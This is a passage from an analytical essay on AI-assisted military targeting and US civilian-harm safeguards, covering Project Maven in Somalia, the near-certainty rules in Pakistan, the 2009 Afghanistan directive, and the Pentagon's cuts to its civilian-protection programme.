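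### Maven in Somalia

If an army's own casualty records are unreliable, an outside count may be a better way to judge whether new software has made targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026) tried this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept. The Pentagon introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017, and the figures cover the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them.

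| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The rise in the rate is uncertain. About 9 strikes in the first period (1 in 7) and at least 31 in the second (1 in 5) reportedly harmed civilians, and with numbers that small, the difference could be chance.

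The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia. The rules had required *near certainty* that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, the strictest US standard for drone strikes outside war zones. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed that standard by declaring part of the country an area of active hostilities. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

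Those changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike even without Maven. To isolate Maven's effect, someone would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, under the same rules. Nobody outside the military can do that, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The investigation itself calls drawing significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible".

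The figures therefore do not show that Maven killed more civilians. They also do not support the claim that it made strikes more accurate, which Palantir repeated in its reply when it called its technology critical to protecting civilians. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, early versions of the software correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the first models on drone footage from there.

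### The vehicle at Barisha

Software can also detect an object correctly and still contribute to a mistake. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies one of the people in the vehicle as Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer on his way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends, and he lost his right arm.

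The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. If Barakat's account is true, three farm workers are missing from the official record of the raid's civilian casualties. The detection would still count as a success in any test of whether Maven can find vehicles.

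### From the count back to the software

If an army misclassifies the people it kills, it will also misjudge how well its software works. In the strike on the commander and five other men, the software and its reviewers would get credit for a perfect result. After 100 such strikes, 300 civilians would be dead and the records would show no errors to investigate. Commanders would reasonably become more confident in the software and the quick check.

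The errors can also spread through training data. Suppose developers train software on 1,000 confirmed fighters and then add 500 men whom the army recorded as enemies after killing them. If half of those 500 were civilians, one in six of the software's examples of a fighter would be wrong. The software would learn to treat living near a fighter or riding in his car as a sign that a man is a fighter, and would recommend more men like those the army had killed by mistake. Testing it on the same records would not reveal the problem, because the test would count agreement with the wrong labels as correct.

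No public evidence establishes that an army has retrained targeting software on records of misclassified deaths. But developers have used loose labels before, as Lavender's developers reportedly did for employees of the Internal Security Ministry.

Even a death that the military correctly records as civilian may never count against the software. Airwars reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that none had examined the technology used to select the target. When it asked about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, Central Command first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI. It then said it had no way of knowing whether this was one of 85 strikes that an official had said used AI. Without knowing which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate the software's error rate.

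Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia in 2025, and had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

Bad records also make it harder to argue for a better check. Suppose an officer proposes requiring a second intelligence source and tests the idea on past strikes. The requirement would have held back attacks on 100 men, 40 of them civilians, but the army recorded all 100 as enemies. Unless someone has investigated the deaths independently, his test will appear to show that a second source would have let 100 enemies escape and saved no civilians.

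## Safeguards that widened the check, and what became of them

American presidents and commanders have several times responded to mistaken strikes by requiring their forces to find out more before attacking. Such a rule corrects a check of a single attribute only if it requires someone to establish a fact the check doesn't cover, such as who else is in the house. Civilian deaths fell sharply after two of these rules, but the Trump administration loosened both in 2017. The most ambitious plan lost nearly all its staff in 2025.

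### Near certainty in Pakistan

President Obama announced the best-known rule in May 2013. Outside war zones, US forces could kill a suspect only if he was a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and they could not feasibly capture him. They also needed near certainty that they had identified him correctly and that no civilian would be harmed. The earlier standard, reasonable certainty, had allowed for some civilian deaths.

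Reviewers now had to know who was near the target, which usually meant watching the place for some time. A man's voice on a phone would not have been enough. But under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the agency that nominated a man also made the first decision about whether he was a lawful target.

In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to measure the rule's effect in Pakistan using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records. Officials who had applied the rule told them it took effect 18 to 30 months before the speech, so they dated it to July 2011. The table is calculated from their totals, which use the midpoint of the Bureau's lowest and highest estimates.

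| | Before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 106 | 61 |
| People killed | 2,256 | 680 | 334 |
| Civilians killed | 607 | 83 | 7 |
| Children killed | 182 | 6 | 1 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The midpoints are very uncertain. An earlier Bureau count, which Airwars has archived, ranged from 416 to 953 civilian deaths before the speech. The fall is still too large to be a counting error, but it is harder to show that the rule caused it.

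Raman and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden change at a chosen date. Their model of the civilian deaths *y* in month *m* is:

*y*ₘ = α + β × Cutoffₘ + f(dateₘ) + εₘ

Cutoff is 0 before July 2011 and 1 afterwards, α is the starting level, β is the sudden change at the cut-off, f is the trend over time, and ε is random variation. They estimated β as a drop of 12.6 deaths a month. In a separate simulation, they replaced the death tolls of later strikes with those of randomly chosen earlier ones and concluded that the rule had saved 320 lives.

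The estimate is fragile, partly because of how the researchers chose the date. The interviews gave a window of about a year. The researchers then searched the casualty data for the sharpest break, found it between May and August 2011, and measured the drop there. This method makes the drop look more significant than if they had fixed the date beforehand.

Even with that advantage, the result is uncertain. By their most cautious calculation, there would be about a 7% chance of a drop this large if the rule had no effect. When they widened the window to four years on each side, the drop shrank to 8.5 deaths a month and that chance rose to 14%. They also found no significant jump when they analyzed individual strikes instead of monthly totals.

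In March 2011, a drone hit a tribal assembly at Datta Khel and killed more than 40 people. This strike may have made the later drop look steeper, because it came only four months before the cut-off and the method gives most weight to the months nearest the cut-off.

The study has no comparison area because the researchers lacked suitable data from Afghanistan. War on the Rocks describes improvements under way in the same years, including better drones and more analysts and linguists. Raman and colleagues reply that how much better equipment reduces the risk to civilians depends on the certainty standard. That is plausible, but better equipment and more analysts could also have reduced deaths without a new rule. The paper's strike count is also careless, since it is given as 351 in one place but the table adds up to 430.

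The figures for children are more persuasive, because press reports are much less likely to call a small child a militant than to call a man one. Children killed per strike fell by 94 per cent after July 2011, so the improvement cannot be mainly due to how the dead were labelled. Even if all 81 people killed in the worst strike in the data, in October 2006, had been children, the fall without that strike would still be 89 per cent.

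Adult civilian deaths per strike fell less, by 69 per cent. The paper also wrongly claims that strikes came to kill only their intended targets. It counts everyone who was not a civilian as an intended target, but even after the speech each strike killed between five and six people on average.

Officials could also be nearly certain and still be wrong. In January 2015, a CIA strike in Pakistan killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. Obama said hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe no civilians were present. Surveillance can miss a prisoner who never goes outside, even if it records everyone who enters and leaves a compound.

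The rule probably saved many lives, though nobody can say how many. It is even less clear whether it made the strikes less effective against militants. Lushenko, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, said that protecting civilians in counterterrorism strikes involved no trade-off with military necessity. The study did not measure that, because it counted deaths and not escaped targets or later attacks. Its monthly averages show reported militant deaths falling from about 32 to 17, perhaps because fewer militants were left to attack or because the rule let some escape.

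### A lower standard for adult men

President Trump replaced the 2013 guidance in 2017. Human Rights Watch (2017), commenting on a press report, said that senior officials from several agencies would no longer vet each strike and that commanders would need only reasonable certainty that the target was present. The new guidance, which the White House (2017) kept secret at the time, noted that the United States often holds itself to higher standards than the law of war requires.

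The Biden administration suspended these rules on its first day in office and reviewed how they had worked. *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage summarised the review as finding that the policy was stricter on paper than in practice. According to a report carried by Gulf News, the rules for certain countries often made an exception to the requirement of near certainty about civilian deaths, keeping it for women and children but requiring only reasonable certainty for civilian men.

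Suppose a drone crew sees a woman and an unidentified man enter a target's house. Under the exception, the woman's presence would stop the strike, but the man's would not if officers were reasonably certain he wasn't a civilian. Lavender's reviewers made much the same distinction when they listened for a woman's voice. Men are the people attackers most often mistake for fighters, so the exception lowered the standard where errors were most likely.

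In 2022, Biden signed the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Just Security concluded from press accounts that it again required near certainty about both the target and civilians, and warned that the next administration could undo it. The stricter rules also applied only outside war zones. Biden's interim rules of 2021 did not cover Afghanistan, so they did not govern the Kabul strike that August.

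Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that after Trump returned to office, his administration let lower-level officers authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Broader categories weaken a certainty standard even if its wording stays the same, because it is easier to be nearly certain that a man has some connection with an armed group than that he personally threatens Americans.

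### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009 and in July issued a directive limiting air strikes on houses. Before bombing a compound, commanders had to consider who might be inside. If they did not know and their troops could safely withdraw, they were to let the insurgents go. Troops could still call for an air strike in self-defence when they had no other option.

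The NATO-led command in Afghanistan set up a cell in 2008 to track civilian casualties. Its records let commanders see which tactics were killing civilians. The United Nations mission there kept a separate count.

| Civilian deaths, by UN count | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
| Caused by Afghan government and foreign forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
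| In air strikes by those forces | 552 | 359 | 171 |

Deaths from air strikes fell by 69 per cent in two years, while deaths caused by insurgents rose by 79 per cent. The war was getting worse for civilians in general, so air-strike deaths are unlikely to have fallen just because there was less fighting. This comparison is cruder than the statistical model for Pakistan but in one way more convincing, because the date of the directive is known. Some of the fall may still have come from the arrival of more ground troops, who gave commanders alternatives to bombing.

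The directive was already in force when American helicopters attacked the convoy in Uruzgan, but its limit on bombing houses could not prevent a crew from mistaking travellers for Taliban fighters.

Larry Lewis, a researcher who analysed civilian-casualty incidents for the US military, found that mistaking civilians for the enemy caused roughly half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. The rest were mostly bystanders. A better estimate of the blast can spare bystanders, but not civilians whom the crew has misidentified. CNA, the research organisation where Lewis worked, reported in 2014 that data from Pakistan and Afghanistan pointed to more civilian casualties than official statements suggested.

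Many soldiers objected that the directive put their lives at risk. McChrystal also introduced an award for "courageous restraint". Raman and colleagues write that this initiative soon failed because it saved civilians but increased American casualties. American deaths and troop numbers both roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, so the risk to each soldier changed much less than the number of deaths.

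The average can obscure cases in which a unit needed help and did not get it. At Ganjgal in September 2009, officers refused repeated requests for artillery from an ambushed patrol, and five Americans died. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command post more than the directive. Still, officers who fear causing civilian deaths may apply a rule more strictly than its author intended. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he kept the main limits but told subordinate commanders not to add restrictions.

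In 2017, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. Two years later, the UN counted 700 civilians killed by air strikes, more than in 2008, although that total includes deaths from strikes by the Afghan air force.

### The burden of proof

The 2023 change to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual required commanders to presume that people were civilians, so in principle a reviewer could no longer approve a man as a target merely because nothing showed he was a civilian.

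But the manual set no threshold and did not specify whether a software recommendation counts as information. If a commander takes reasonable certainty to mean 80 per cent, a system the army believes is 90 per cent accurate meets the standard before anyone reviews the name. If he takes it to mean 95 per cent, neither the software nor the additional check for a man's voice is enough. The presumption therefore has little effect on AI recommendations unless the reviewer must also have evidence from another source.

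The Pentagon had a chance to settle the threshold in 2022, when its plan for reducing civilian harm told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms officers use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff had spread common terms through its doctrine, which is only advisory, but had not defined the level of certainty that positive identification requires. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had asked for common terms, not a threshold. That is a fair reading of the instruction, but it leaves each command free to decide what "reasonable certainty" means.

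No public figures show whether the presumption reduced civilian deaths. Measuring its effect would require a record of the strikes that commanders called off because they could not overcome the presumption.

### Staff whose job was to disagree

The 2022 plan, published a year after the Kabul strike, was the Pentagon's broadest attempt to prevent such mistakes. It contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. One objective was to reduce misidentification and cognitive bias, which had both contributed to the strike.

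Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed that strike, had recommended using a red team, a group that challenges the reasoning of the people planning an attack. The 2022 plan called for red teams to help prevent misidentification during targeting. It also called for better information about where civilians lived and worked, and the Pentagon made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for producing it.

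The Army reopened its red-team school and held the first course between August and October 2023. Joint Special Operations Command, which had hunted suspects in Afghanistan and Yemen by tracking their phones, developed training on cognitive bias and added it to mission rehearsals. Civilian-harm specialists joined the regional commands. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), they sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on proposed strikes.

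By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the inspector general's report gives both figures). It never fully completed any of them. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) focused on the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, but some of the failures came before he took office. Until December 2024, the steering committee had not said which offices were responsible for which actions, and many commands struggled to hire qualified people. The Army was building a shared database of civilian-harm incidents, but testers found it unusable.

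No one can tell whether the plan reduced harm. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measures for the plan, but the Pentagon disagreed. The inspector general noted that most of the commands had not carried out strikes recently, so the new staff had few chances to show what they could do.

Early in 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the programme's staff, reduce it to a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Defense One reported that nine commanders chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command wanted to keep its 16 specialists and warned of an "increased risk of target misidentification" without them. The commanders said that the programme made their forces more precise and more lethal, even though they would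 have borne any delay or lost opportunity that the specialists caused.

The Army's acting secretary disagreed, calling the programme redundant, and wanted Congress to repeal the law behind it. That objection has some merit, since lawyers, intelligence analysts and targeting staff already have a duty to protect civilians. But they were also in place when strikes killed civilians in Kabul and Uruzgan. Hegseth objected on broader grounds, telling senior officers there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

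Hegseth cut the programme far more deeply than the commanders had advised. By the start of the Iran war, the programme, which had cost about $80 million a year, had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists but had one. The staff's work included finding out how civilians were using a place, though nobody can establish that a full staff would have stopped the strike on the Minab school.

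*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the reversal contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without redress. The first claim is probably true but hard to prove, because the cuts coincided with much larger bombing campaigns. The Pentagon has acknowledged that 153 civilians were killed and 243 wounded in Yemen in the spring of 2025.

Congress had tried to make the reforms permanent. Hunke, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, notes that Congress mandated the policy on civilian harm in 2019 and that work on it began during Trump's first term. A separate law required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected lessons from past strikes. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that requirement. It also argued that it was still complying with the law because the center had some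 full-time staff.

Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says the inspector general found that the Pentagon was violating its own policy and federal law. The inspector general wrote more cautiously that the department "may not comply" with its policy. In either case, the law kept the centre open without ensuring that it had enough staff to do its job.

In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35 per cent of the old total. Under the plan, the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, and every regional command could rebuild its team. Defense One reported that the regional commanders supported him. By early December, Hegseth had not publicly announced a decision, and a wider review of the policy was due by the end of the month. The Army had closed the red-team school again for lack of money,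 and the Joint Staff was exploring whether the University at Albany could provide the training.

### Errors that outsiders found

General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, initially called the Kabul strike "righteous". Reporters from *The New York Times* then reconstructed the day of Zemari Ahmadi, the aid worker whose car the strike hit. They examined security-camera footage from his office and interviewed his family and colleagues, so unlike the drone crews, they could ask what he had been carrying. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week after they published.

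In December 2021, the journalist Azmat Khan showed that this problem went well beyond Kabul. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, she obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible. In all these assessments, investigators had visited a strike site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice.

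By the military's count, misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of cases. At the about 100 sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. In west Mosul in 2017, for example, an aircraft struck a vehicle that the military believed to be a car bomb. Khan found that it was carrying Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting.

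Her 17 per cent comes from sites that she did not choose at random, and she could reach only some of them, so it is not an error rate for the whole air campaign. But her findings differ from the military's in the way one would expect if reviewers return to the video that caused the mistake. A family in a car may look just as suspicious on the second viewing, even though their neighbours could tell the reviewers who they were.

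Khan's work also casts doubt on an assumption behind the estimate of 320 lives saved in Pakistan. Raman and colleagues treated civilian deaths as effectively random and cited her article for the claim that drones hit their targets with "near-unerring accuracy". But Khan found that the deaths had recurring causes, such as misread video and undetected civilians, which a review could look for before an attack.

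Outside criticism has helped produce several of the safeguards. Obama said that complaints from human rights groups, even ones he thought unfair, probably kept officials "on their toes". The Intercept (2025) linked the Pentagon's later spending on civilian protection to years of investigations by journalists, advocacy groups and the military itself. Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, ordered the 2022 plan about six weeks after Khan's article appeared.

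Outsiders need to know which strikes took place. In 2016, Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish yearly totals of strikes and deaths outside war zones. Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019 but left the rest of the order in force, including the Pentagon's duty to consider information from all relevant sources when it investigates civilian deaths. Congress separately requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year, so the public mainly lost information about the CIA's strikes.

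CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) noted that the count in the Pentagon's own report for 2025 excluded everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Yearly totals alone would not have exposed a mistake like the one in Kabul, but investigators would know where to start if the Pentagon published the date and location of each strike.

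### Rules that require only a human

The rules that most directly address human control of machines are less specific about what the human must know. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as testing and senior review of certain new weapons. These safeguards help against a weapon that behaves unpredictably, but they do not specify what a reviewer must establish about a person recommended as a target.

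Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have worked on similar language. In their 2025 draft, they called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on the types of target and on where and for how long a weapon could operate. The draft dealt with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, so it would not cover a system like Lavender, which only recommends people.

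The table applies each rule to an officer who has a software recommendation and has heard a man's voice on the phone.

| Rule | What someone must establish | Would the man's voice be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons, 2023 | No particular fact about the person | The directive does not rule it out |
| UN draft text, 2025 | No particular fact about the person | The draft would not apply |
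| Law of War Manual, 2023 | Information indicating that he is a lawful target | No, but the software's score might count |
| Afghanistan directive, 2009 | Whether civilians may be in the house | No |
| Near certainty, 2013 | His identity, his presence and the absence of civilians | No |

Even a specific rule can become a formality if reviewers only have to tick a box marked "near certainty". They should also have to record who identified the target and when, so that an auditor can check the entry against the original intelligence.

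Commanders could reasonably object to a long list of requirements in an emergency, because a patrol under fire may have no time to find a second source and an enemy who knows the rules can shelter among families. The 2009 directive partly addressed this by allowing troops to bomb a house when they had no other way to defend themselves. An officer choosing names from a list of 37,000 rarely faces such an emergency.
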